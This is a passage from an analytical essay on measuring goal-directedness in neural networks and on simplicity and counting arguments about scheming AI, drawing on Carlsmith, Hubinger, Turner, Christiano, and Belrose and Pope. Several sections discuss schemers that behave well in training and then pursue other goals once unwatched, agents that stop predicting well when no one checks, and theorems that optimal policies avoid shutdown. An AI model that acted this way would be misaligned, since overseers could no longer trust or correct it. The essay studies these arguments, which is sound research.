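A network that reads both options together can produce cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which models people's preferences between a language model's answers, uses a formula with both kinds of term:

margin of *i* over *j* = *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) + *v*ᵢᵀ*W**v*ⱼ.

Here *r* scores one option at a time. The last term combines a list of numbers for one option, *v*ᵢ, with a list for the other, using a grid of weights *W*. This term can produce a cycle. Suppose A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle and the term is the sine of the angle from one option to the other. It is then 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A, so each beats the next.

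If the separate scores of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, they outweigh this term, so C loses to A by 2 − 0.87 = 1.13 and the network ranks the options A, B, C. If the scores are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, C beats A by 0.67 and the cycle remains.

A network that reads both options may also favour whichever comes first. Its choice between two options can then depend on their order, so the table above no longer applies. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) handles the same problem in human ratings by adding a separate term for position.

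### Splitting choices into a ranking and a cycle

We can also find the part of a network's margins that a utility function explains. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits any complete set of margins into a part made of differences between scores and a part made of cycles. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole.

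Suppose a network prefers A to B by 4, B to C by 4 and A to C by 2. To find an option's score, we add its margins over the other options, counting losses as negative, and divide by the number of options. The scores are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C.

| Pair | Network's margin | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B over C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C over A | −2 | −4 | 2 |

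The part of the margins that the scores don't explain forms a cycle. The squares of the three margins add up to 36, with 24 coming from the scores and 12 from the cycle.

This network's choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but its margins still contain a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) distinguishes between fitting a ranking and having margins without cycles. Choice probabilities are stochastically transitive if some overall ordering is compatible with all of them, which is a weaker requirement than being differences between scores. A utility function over outcomes that are certain needs only the ordering. The margins contain more information, but treating a larger margin as a stronger preference requires a further assumption.

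The scores explain two thirds of this network's squared margins, which is the average we would expect by chance. If we draw all the margins independently from a bell curve centred on zero, the scores explain a fraction 2/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of options. That is two thirds for three options and 20 per cent for ten. Any claim that a network's choices are mostly a ranking needs a comparison with the chance level for its number of options.

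For a pure cycle, the method gives all the options the same score, so the best-fitting utility function is indifferent between them. The choice model with 10 per cent errors divided most of the probability among three strict rankings of the same options. Neither answer is wrong, since they come from different assumptions about what a cycle means.

### Coherence as a ratio of two probabilities

Most systems that matter for alignment act in a sequence of situations, not on isolated pairs. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, developed a measure for such systems in a project that the alignment researcher Richard Ngo mentored. Their basic setting is a Markov decision process, a set of states with a set of actions in each, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. They compare two ways of picking a policy at random:

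- Uniform policy sampling picks a random action for every state.
- Uniform reward sampling gives every state or transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards.

The measure for a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | reward sampling) ÷ P(π | policy sampling).

A policy scores highly if it is optimal for unusually many reward functions. In terms of the earlier formula, reward sampling uses a choice model in which agents are optimal and a weighting in which all rewards are equally plausible.

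For example, the depot's van can be in the north or the south and can stay or move each day, so there are four policies. Policy sampling gives each one a probability of ¼. If the reward depends only on which town the van is in, the optimal policy is to drive to the better town and stay there. Reward sampling gives "end up in the north" and "end up in the south" a probability of ½ each, so both have G = 2. "Always stay put" and "always move" have G = 0. The value for "always stay put" agrees with Wentworth and Lorell's result that a van that stays wherever it is has no real preference between towns.

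For larger problems Xu and Rivera can't add up the probabilities, because there are too many reward functions and a tiny change in one can change the optimal policy. They estimate the ratio with a classifier, a model trained to predict which of the two methods produced a policy. If half the policies come from each method and *p* is the classifier's probability that a policy came from reward sampling, then G = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). In the van example, a perfect classifier would assign "end up in the north" a *p* of ⅔, so G would be ⅔ ÷ ⅓ = 2, as before.

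A third method, uniform sparsity sampling, is another choice of *w*(*u*). It gives rewards to a random subset of states or transitions and leaves the rest near zero. Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, since a few rewards take less space to write down than many. They expected policies for sparse rewards to be more far-sighted, because the reward may be many steps away.

### What the classifiers picked up

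Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 small decision processes with 10 states, 4 actions and at least one action in every state that leaves the system where it is. They solved half of them for sparse rewards and assigned random policies to the other half. The best predictor of a policy's origin was how often it stayed in the same state permanently, which the policies solved for rewards did less. The next best was how many other states could be reached from the states it visited, and this number was higher for the policies solved for rewards. A small neural network predicted a policy's origin no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

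The classifiers could not reliably distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones in these small worlds. The measure also depended on the structure of the world. When Xu and Rivera chose the transition probabilities at random, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, so there was little to detect.

Next they used Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states in which a cab must pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, then trained classifiers on a map of the environment's states and actions. This time the classifiers could separate the two groups, with a test loss below 0.2.

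Xu and Rivera then checked what the classifiers had learned. They took policies trained on the ordinary Taxi task and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the cab got stuck in loops. Such a policy no longer consistently pursues any final state, so its score should have dropped, but the classifiers rated it about the same as before. Swapping every action for another while preserving which actions left the cab in place made no difference either. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers measured something like how often a policy stays put, and they call their Taxi tests inconclusive. I would put more weight on this failure than on the low test loss, because a measure of coherence should give low scores to the scrambled policies.

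Their third experiment used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model. They fine-tuned copies on maths problems, computing the loss on every token (the ordinary loss) or on only one or ten random tokens per text, and trained a classifier on the models' internal activations. On a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the ordinary ones. Its accuracy was above 70 per cent for the ordinary loss. It also labelled a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

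This shows that activations carry traces of how a model was trained. It is weak evidence about goals, because a loss on one token per text is not a reward for reaching one state, and the model's task in every case was to predict maths solutions. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up side effects of fine-tuning.

### Goals against simple reflexes

Comparing a policy with random behaviour is a weak test of whether it has a goal. A sorter that sends everything North is far from random, but that doesn't make it purposeful. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-directed behaviour with simple reflexes instead. Its "device" maps recent inputs directly to outputs. Its "agent" has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. Both hypotheses start with a probability of ½, which is then updated on the observed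 behaviour using Bayes' theorem.

The probability of the behaviour under the agent hypothesis is Σ *w*(*u*)P(behaviour|*u*), which, as before, combines a prior weight with a likelihood. The experiments have only four possible goals, each a coloured balloon in a grid, and weight them equally. A device can react to the cell in front of it and its last action, which allows about 10¹⁴ devices.

The odds were about 940 to 1 that a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because reflexes explained the long route so badly. Triangles that ran in circles or followed walls were clearly classified as devices. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts wall-following well, and the desire it might suggest, to avoid walls, was not among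 the four goals. Both explanations fit random movement poorly, but the device explanation had a probability of 92 per cent.

Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device therefore depends on which goals and reflexes are listed, in theory as well as in these small tests. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting every computable utility function by 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff induction. But if devices can also be arbitrary programs, a program that includes a general planner can imitate any agent with a fixed increase in length.

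Kosoy has proposed a measure that directly compares the lengths of programs and utility functions. For a given utility function, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy and subtracts the length of the utility function. The measure is the largest such difference across all utility functions. A good chess program scores highly because "win" is short and every program that plays that well is presumably long. The 0-or-1 scoring of histories gives almost no difference. As Xu and Rivera note, computing this measure would require searching all utility functions and all possible computers.

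### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a utility function helps to predict what a system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses a choice model that makes as few other assumptions as possible. For a single decision, the probability of action *a* is

P(*a*) = e^(β*U*(*a*)) ÷ Σ e^(β*U*(*a*′)),

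where *U*(*a*) is the action's expected utility and β sets how reliably the system picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random. MEG picks the β that predicts the behaviour best, takes the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actual choices, and subtracts the same average for random guessing.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best β is ln 2, which makes the model match the mouse's 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

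A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has high MEG, because β can be negative. MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, not whether the mouse likes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. That would amount to a convention that utility is whatever a system's choices tend to raise. MEG doesn't change if we multiply the utilities by a constant or add a constant to them, which fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. It is zero for anything the system can't affect.

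When the utility function is unknown, MEG uses the best-fitting one from a chosen class. It therefore needs no *w*(*u*), but the choice of class has much the same effect. In tests on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a gust of wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell, since a larger goal is easier to reach. MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were rewarded.

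A similar ambiguity affects goals at different times. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a later variable only through certain earlier ones, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variables as towards the later one. An agent that cares about next week will therefore also seem to care about tomorrow. This helps an observer who can only watch for a day, but a variable with a high score may be a means instead of an end.

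The choice of variables can also make MEG meaningless. If we measure goal-directedness towards the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

### Networks with random weights

A limited search found no study that applies any of these measures to untrained networks. The closest is *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* by Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), who generated many small networks with random weights and ran them on standard control tasks without any training. Some did well, and the researchers concluded that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. But they measured scores on tasks set by the benchmarks' designers, and a network can score well on an easy task through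 a reflex that happens to work.

The missing experiment looks fairly easy to run for small worlds. It would change only the denominator of Xu and Rivera's ratio, drawing policies by randomising a network's weights instead of picking actions at random. One could also draw random networks and compute the average G of their policies.

The van example suggests that the result will depend on details that seem unimportant, such as what the network's outputs mean. Random networks often compute constant functions, like the buzzer that never sounds. If the van's two outputs mean "stay" and "move", the constant policies are to always stay and to move every day, and both have G = 0. If the outputs mean "drive to the north" and "drive to the south", the constant policies are to go to one town and remain there, and both have G = 2. Whether such a network is coherent therefore depends on how its outputs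 are labeled. An experimenter would have to try several ways of connecting a network to its world before generalizing about the neural network prior.

### Why behaviour does not reveal a represented utility function

One of the depot's two machines computes expected utilities, and the other follows a card of rules. If the card covers every situation the depot can produce, both machines compute the same function f. G, MEG and the probability of being an agent depend only on the behaviour and the world around it, so each gives both machines the same score.

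Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo can play Go well without search, and they say it strongly invites a description in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. This description may be useful for predicting moves even if no part of the network compares outcomes when choosing a move.

Behaviour can still be indirect evidence of mechanism. If a chess player does well in new positions, it isn't just reading its moves from a card, but it could be using either a search or an amortised mapping. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internal algorithm might show which variables its goals concern, and that the findings might hold up better in new situations. They plan to apply MEG to utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input.

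For the prior, this means that P(*u*) in the formula at the start can only be the probability of an as-if utility function. P(f) has already added together all the weight settings that compute f, including any that contain a utility function and any that don't. To find the probability of a represented utility function, we have to go back to the weights:

P(*u* represented) = ∫ 1[θ represents *u*] *p*(θ) dθ.

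This has the same form as the definition of P(f), and the distribution *p*(θ) is known. But there is no agreed test for whether a given setting of the weights represents *u*.

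## Which goals the prior would favour: the arguments from simplicity and from counting

Without an agreed test for whether a network represents a utility function, nobody can measure how much prior probability each utility function gets, so alignment researchers have relied on two indirect arguments. Some infer from the finding that networks favour simple functions that they also favour simple goals. Others count the possible goals of each kind and infer that training will probably produce one of the more numerous kind. Both groups have mostly used these arguments to predict that trained systems will pursue goals their designers didn't want.

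### From short descriptions to short goals

The simplicity argument has four premises:

1. Among functions that fit the training data, networks favour those with short descriptions.
2. The description of a goal-directed system includes its goal.
3. Some goals have shorter descriptions than others.
4. The rest of the description is about equally long whatever the goal.

If all four conditions hold, the prior favours systems whose goals have short descriptions. Suppose two parcel sorters have the same model of the depot and plan in the same way. One's goal is "clear the belt", which takes 10 bits to describe, and the other's is "do what the customer would want", which takes 30. If both do equally well in training and each extra bit of description halves a system's probability, the belt-clearer is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely.

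The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's more elaborate version of this argument begins with universal priors, such as the one in Solomonoff induction. A universal prior gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a given computable prior assigns. If that fraction is small, the universal prior can do much worse than the computable one until there are enough data.

Christiano imagines a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row. A program of 1,000 characters in an ordinary language needs 10,000 in this one. But a programmer could write an interpreter for the ordinary language. If the interpreter has 300 characters, it takes 3,000 in the repetitive language, and the program it reads still takes 1,000. The total is 4,000, so the version with the interpreter is 6,000 characters shorter and far more probable. The most probable explanation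 of the data therefore contains a second, better prior, which favours programs that are short in the ordinary language.

Christiano expects that an intelligent agent could serve as the interpreter. An agent trying to predict something can work out a better prior by reasoning, for example by discarding hypotheses under which nobody would exist to make predictions. If the agent's description is short compared with the reduction in description length that the better prior allows, the universal prior favours predictors that contain such an agent. Many goals would lead an agent to predict well as long as doing so was useful to it. The goal with the shortest description might be unrelated to prediction, and an agent with that goal might stop predicting well once nobody could check.

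Christiano also has a less dramatic worry, that the neural network prior may work better for agents with simple goals because those agents never need to answer the hard questions people care about. He thinks both problems could affect neural networks, but he is unsure how serious they are in practice. He would like to fix them by finding a better prior. The version of the argument about Solomonoff induction is still disputed, and in one of the posts on it listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, the writer reports a change of mind.

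### What "simple" means

The first premise depends on what we mean by a short description. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three senses of "simple" in his report *Scheming AIs*:

- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python.
- Parameter simplicity is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.
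- Trivial simplicity is just high prior probability under another name.

People easily slip into using "simple" in the trivial sense, to mean only "probable". If anyone in a town of a thousand could be the murderer, "a man did it" is more probable than "a brown-haired man with a dog did it", and we might call it simpler for that reason. But in this sense the first premise is true by definition, so it can't help us find out which goals are probable.

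Carlsmith suspects that the theoretical upper bound on the probability of complex functions may be partly trivial in the same way, because for any distribution over weights we can devise a code that gives short descriptions to the functions that come up often. He finds the experiments with random networks more interesting because they measure complexity by compression, without using the probabilities.

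He mostly works with parameter simplicity. It doesn't depend on a choice of programming language, and a network can run short of weights. An algorithm that uses few weights leaves more of them for other jobs, so it should help the network score well in training. Randomly chosen weights should also be more likely to implement it, because more of them can take any value.

A bias towards simple functions helps networks predict because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation does not apply to goals, since there is no true goal in the world for a network to match. The bias might still affect goals as a side effect, but its success at prediction isn't evidence that it does.

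### Simple goals and simple functions

The binary digits of π show a gap between the first premise and the third. A short program can print them, but standard compression methods, like those used in the experiments on the prior, find no pattern in them. A chess player whose only goal is to win might also have a short program, while the full table of its moves would look complicated by the same measure. The finding that random networks rarely compute complicated-looking functions is therefore evidence that the prior does not favour such a player, even though its goal is simple.

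The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose a sorter values parcels by a formula with twenty terms, but in every situation that arises in the depot the fast chute comes out best. The sorter's function is constant, and random networks compute constant functions often. If a planner *p*, which includes a model of the depot, turns a utility function *u* into a function f, then

K(f) ≤ K(*u*) + K(*p*) + a constant.

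A short goal and a short planner guarantee a short program for f, but f can also have a short program when the goal is long. The prior can favour the constant function without favouring any of the goals that would lead to it. The twenty-term formula's share of the function's probability depends on *w*(*u*).

### Whether a goal is a separate part

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose version of the argument Carlsmith examines, treats the complexity of a system as a sum:

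complexity = world model + optimisation procedure + goal.

He keeps the first two terms the same for every system he compares, so only the goals differ. This assumes that a network has something like a goal slot, whose contents we could change without changing the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call the view behind this assumption "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many habits for different situations, some of which people may then describe as a goal.

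Their main evidence is that networks usually perform better when trained as a whole for one task than when assembled from reusable modules. They quote Millidge's explanation that full flexibility takes a lot of capacity. A sorter that could take on any goal would have to record the colour of every parcel and the weight of every driver, in case a future goal concerned them. Training it for one task would not favour using weights to store those details.

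Carlsmith has a related doubt about the fourth premise. A system that behaves well only as a means to another end has to work out when good behaviour serves that end. That reasoning may need extra weights, which could cancel out whatever the shorter goal saved.

Neither point shows that goals can't be partly separate. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that people have no tidy goal slot, yet some change to a person's brain would presumably lead them to pursue something different with the same skill. In the parcel sorter that computes expected utilities, a technician can likewise change the 0.6 for a late parcel without changing anything else.

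Belrose and Pope also argue that a separate inner goal might not govern what a system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system samples *N* operation plans from a language model, scores each one with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. When *N* is small, the choice mostly reflects which plans the language model tends to generate. If the model generates some plan once in a billion attempts, the system can choose it at most *N* times in a billion, however low its score, which is at most once in a million when *N* is 1,000.

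Belrose and Pope say that a very large *N* would not produce cunning ways of avoiding lawsuits either. The system would instead find plans that the classifier misjudges, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. This seems plausible for a classifier that has learned only from past plans. But a hospital that stops operating is also a bad result, and the system would reliably minimise the classifier's score. It therefore has a represented utility function, by the convention that utility is whatever a system's choices tend to raise, though not the one its designers intended.

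### The price of pointing to a concept

Human values seem to need a long description, since nobody has managed to write them down. That would put them at a disadvantage under the third premise. However, a network that already represents a concept doesn't have to encode it again to pursue it.

Carlsmith first estimates how many weights a concept takes up. Suppose a language model has a trillion weights and devotes 1 per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept would then take about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. Even these weights don't affect the comparison between an honest system and one that only pretends to be honest, because both need the concept. The comparison depends instead on the weights needed to connect the concept to the system's choices. Hubinger describes this connection as a pointer, an instruction like "go for that".

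Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵. We can give each one a different string of 50 bits, so an efficient pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. Carlsmith assumes one weight per bit, so the goal with the shortest pointer would save at most 50 weights compared with an average one, a twenty-billionth of the model's weights. He concludes that the differences in simplicity between goals may be very small.

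The fraction may be the wrong measure, though, because if each bit halves a goal's probability, 50 extra bits make it about 10¹⁵ times less likely, whatever the size of the rest of the network. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects systems in proportion to their simplicity, and without that assumption a saving of 50 weights may hardly matter. Whether 50 bits matter therefore depends on how much probability falls with each bit. The Boolean experiments measured this for whole functions in small networks, but nobody has measured it for pointers.

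A goal's probability also depends on how long the pointers to its concepts are. An efficient code gives short pointers to concepts that come up often, with a length of about log₂(1/frequency) bits. If a depot's model uses the concept of a customer complaint once in a thousand steps, the pointer takes about 10 bits. If it uses the concept of hydrogen once in a million steps, that pointer takes about 20. Avoiding complaints would then be about a thousand times as probable a goal as making hydrogen, even if hydrogen is simpler to define.

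Carlsmith argues that if training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a network should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. That might be "maximise hydrogen", even if the network was trained to collect gold coins. He doubts that this would happen. He adds that if concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, this favours both the intended goal and the goal of getting reward.

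On this account, human values could be simple to specify in a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want. But "what the raters approve of" would be simple to specify for the same reason, and so would other similar goals. The account also applies only after pretraining. A network with random weights has no concepts for a goal to point to, so at that stage the specification of every goal has to include its own description of the world.

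### The cost of computing an action

The simplicity argument leaves out running time, and a program with a short description can take a long time to run. The chess program that searches four moves ahead is short but has to examine 810,000 positions, whereas a stored mapping from positions to moves is much longer but gives a move immediately.

How much a program's running time matters depends on how we penalise it. One standard measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length in bits. Suppose the search program is 5,000 bits long and takes 1,000 steps for each position, or 810 million steps in all. The logarithm adds about 30 bits, for a total of about 5,030. If the stored mapping needs a million bits, the search program's total is still far lower.

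A network that runs once has no loop, so in the simplest design it needs a separate set of weights for each position it evaluates. If evaluating a position takes 1,000 weights, the search needs 810 million, while a stored mapping might need only one million. The size of the search now grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of their logarithm, which makes the stored mapping the simpler of the two. Like Millidge's doubts about internal search, this counts against a long search within a single pass, but much less against one spread over written reasoning.

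The same consideration applies to Christiano's argument. An agent that works out a better prior and then uses it has a short description but needs a lot of computation, possibly more than a network of fixed size can ever perform.

Deception might also take extra computation, since a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and the story it tells. Belrose and Pope add two more reasons to think networks would not favour it. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to implement. Networks also tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a deceptive system would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody was watching.

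Written reasoning weakens the first of these points, because it allows a long chain of steps without a deep network. Teney and colleagues' experiments suggest that the second applies to common designs, but training can overcome it when fitting the data requires it. For example, language models learn to respond to the word "not", which can reverse the right answer to a question. One commenter also expects running time to matter less as networks grow, because larger networks can run algorithms that need more computation. Description length would then have more influence on which algorithms are favoured.

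### Goals that share a best action

The counting argument is simpler: there are many more goals of kind X than of kind Y, and nothing favours Y in particular, so a trained system will probably have a goal of kind X. The best mathematical example is a theorem from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem concerns actions that are best for most goals, so applying it doesn't require predicting a system's goal.

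Suppose the depot's van comes to a fork. The left road leads to a scrapyard, which the van can never leave. The right road leads to a junction, from which it can go to either of two towns and stay there. We draw a reward for the scrapyard and for each town independently from the same continuous distribution. The van's only goal is to maximise its average reward in the long run, so it should go left if the scrapyard has the highest reward and right otherwise. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best two times in three.

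The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Take any three different rewards, say 5, 3 and 1. There are six ways to assign them to the three places:

| Scrapyard | First town | Second town | Best road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | left |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | left |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | right |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | right |

Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. When they write that most reward functions favour going right, they mean that in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left. Their proof swaps rewards between the smaller set of outcomes and a matching part of the larger one. Exchanging the rewards of the scrapyard and the first town turns any reward function that made left strictly best into one that makes right strictly best. The swap never turns two different reward functions into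 the same one, so those favouring left can't outnumber those favouring right.

The general theorem covers any two sets of long-run outcomes where the larger contains a copy of the smaller. For example, a switched-off machine might stay in one state forever, while a running machine can settle in any of 99 others. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, staying on is optimal 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown and keep options open. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average best reward an agent can obtain. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is ½ for an agent stuck in one state and ⅔ for an agent that can choose between two.

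This result depends on the van's goal taking later stops into account. If the goal depended only on the next stop, the choice would be between the scrapyard and the junction, and each road would be best half the time.

The distribution over rewards matters even more. If the designer gives the scrapyard a reward of 1 and the towns 0, left is always best. If the scrapyard's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 and each town's anything from 0 to 1, right is best only one time in three. If all three rewards have the same range but the two towns' rewards are always equal, right is best half the time, because the towns then count as one outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every rearrangement equally is a choice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

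Their theorem does not involve a neural network. Whether it applies to the prior depends on whether random weights are equally likely to give each of the three places the highest score, which in turn depends on the network's inputs. Suppose each place has its own input and its own random weights, drawn from the same distribution, and the network scores each place separately. Each place is then equally likely to score highest, so ties aside, right is best two times in three, as in the theorem. Now suppose the only input is the distance from the depot, which is 0 for the scrapyard, 1 for the first town and 2 for the second, and the score is this distance times one random weight. The second town scores highest if the weight is positive, and the scrapyard does if it is negative. The first town can never score highest, and right is best only half the time.

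The theorem also applies to optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more broadly. But a trained network may be far from optimal, and it need not pursue the reward function used to train it.

### The same count applied to addition

The best-known counting argument about trained systems concerns schemers, which behave well in training so that they can pursue another goal later. Almost any long-term goal could lead a system to do this, whereas a system that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. So, in some sense, there are more schemers among the systems that score well. Carlsmith thinks that because a system could end up as a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves serious weight until someone gives a reason why training would avoid it. He doesn't predict scheming directly from the count, and he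 admits that his reasoning is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network learns to add two numbers, each from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828.

A training set of 992 problems leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit it perfectly. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero. By the counting argument, networks should therefore memorise the 992 answers and fail on everything else, but in the experiment behind the example they generalised.

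This argument repeats the No Free Lunch count with a larger table. Belrose and Pope also show that networks generalise even though bad solutions exist. They describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen data. Those networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training from the same region of weight space reached 98.5 per cent.

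Belrose and Pope blame both bad predictions on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. The rule works for the faces of a die because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. If we applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, we would predict that dice often stop on a corner. They conclude that counting gives no reason to fear scheming, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Turner came to agree about the counting argument, and in his later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he rates the evidence from it at about zero.

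The addition example refutes the idea that training picks at random from all functions that fit. It is much weaker evidence about which goal a network will have, because the test problems come from the same source as the training problems. At the depot, the letter rule and the border rule would both pass a test on more northern labels with blue borders. Similarly, two systems with different goals can pass every test on which those goals call for the same behaviour. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning strongly favours networks that generalise as people want, since it would not be economically useful otherwise. A commenter offered a different explanation, that people have learned to predict how networks generalise, and that they collect more data when they don't like the result.

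Belrose and Pope make a similar comparison for simplicity, between a network that learns to add and one that memorises the training answers and outputs a constant everywhere else. The memorising network is more complex, though it sounds simpler, because it has to store the answers. With 19,999 possible sums, each answer takes about 14 bits, so 992 of them take about 14,000 bits, and a program for addition is far shorter. The simplicity argument therefore makes the right prediction about addition, so this comparison doesn't discredit it.

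### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Hubinger replied that counting functions is never sound and that he had never meant to do it. He counts algorithms, or settings of the weights, including all the settings that compute the same function. A commenter on Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also noted that the people known for counting arguments don't generally endorse the version that counts functions.

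In the addition example, counting programs gives the right prediction, while counting functions does not. Suppose every program has 20,000 bits and addition takes 500 of them. The other bits can be anything, like the toy computer's spare memory, so there are 2^19,500 programs that add. A program that memorises the answers uses 14,000 bits to store them, which leaves 6,000 free, so there are at most about 2^6,000 such programs. Programs that add therefore outnumber those that memorise by a factor of at least about 2^13,500, even though they all compute the same function and the memorising programs compute a huge variety of functions.

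Applied to goals, this gives each goal a weight of 2^(−length), and the weight of a class of goals is the sum over its members. Suppose a thousand goals would each lead to scheming and take 20 bits, and a single goal that leads to honest behaviour takes 8. The thousand have a combined weight of 1,000 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.001, and the single goal has a weight of 1 ÷ 2⁸, or about 0.004, so the honest goal is about four times as likely. If the thousand goals took 15 bits each, their combined weight would be about 0.03, and they would be nearly eight times as likely as the honest one. The counting argument therefore depends on the length of the goals as well as their number, and so requires every assumption that the simplicity argument does.

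Hubinger said in a talk that essentially only one model shares human goals exactly, more models point to a description of those goals, and a vast number could behave well as a means to something else. A critic objected that this can't be a count of weight settings, since a great many settings compute any given function. Hubinger replied that the talk was a high-level explanation.

Belrose responded that it is unclear what "algorithm" means here. She suspected that Hubinger believed there are definite facts about which algorithm a network implements, that such an algorithm is something like a circuit or a computer program and distinct from the network itself, and that we can count such algorithms. She rejected all three claims. If she is right, the figure of 500 bits for addition is a fact about a programming language, and we can't apply it to a network. She also objected that weighting programs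 by length is not indifference, because it assumes that short programs are likelier. Hubinger replied that nobody has to assume this, because it follows from making each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The two sides came closest to agreeing about a prior whose mathematics is known. As the layers of a randomly weighted network get wider, its outputs approach a Gaussian process, in which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve that researchers can calculate. Hubinger agreed that a counting argument should use this kind of prior, but thought it would be hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose told him to make that argument and said she had not seen one. Even if someone did, the calculation would give the probabilities of functions rather than goals.

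Another participant suggested counting the quantities that a network computes. A capable network makes many long-range predictions but needs only one quantity that closely tracks reward, so a quantity picked at random to be its goal would probably be about the distant future. Researchers could at least look for these quantities in a real network. But the argument assumes that the network has a slot that holds its goal, and training doesn't fill that slot at random.

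### Choosing what to count

A forum discussion in 2026 traced the disagreement to an old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how we draw it:

| How we pick the chord | Chance that it is longer |
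|---|---|
| Two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| A random point along a random radius, as the chord's midpoint | 1/2 |
| A random point inside the circle, as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different. The writer who raised the puzzle argued that "a random goal" is just as undefined until someone specifies the process that generates it.

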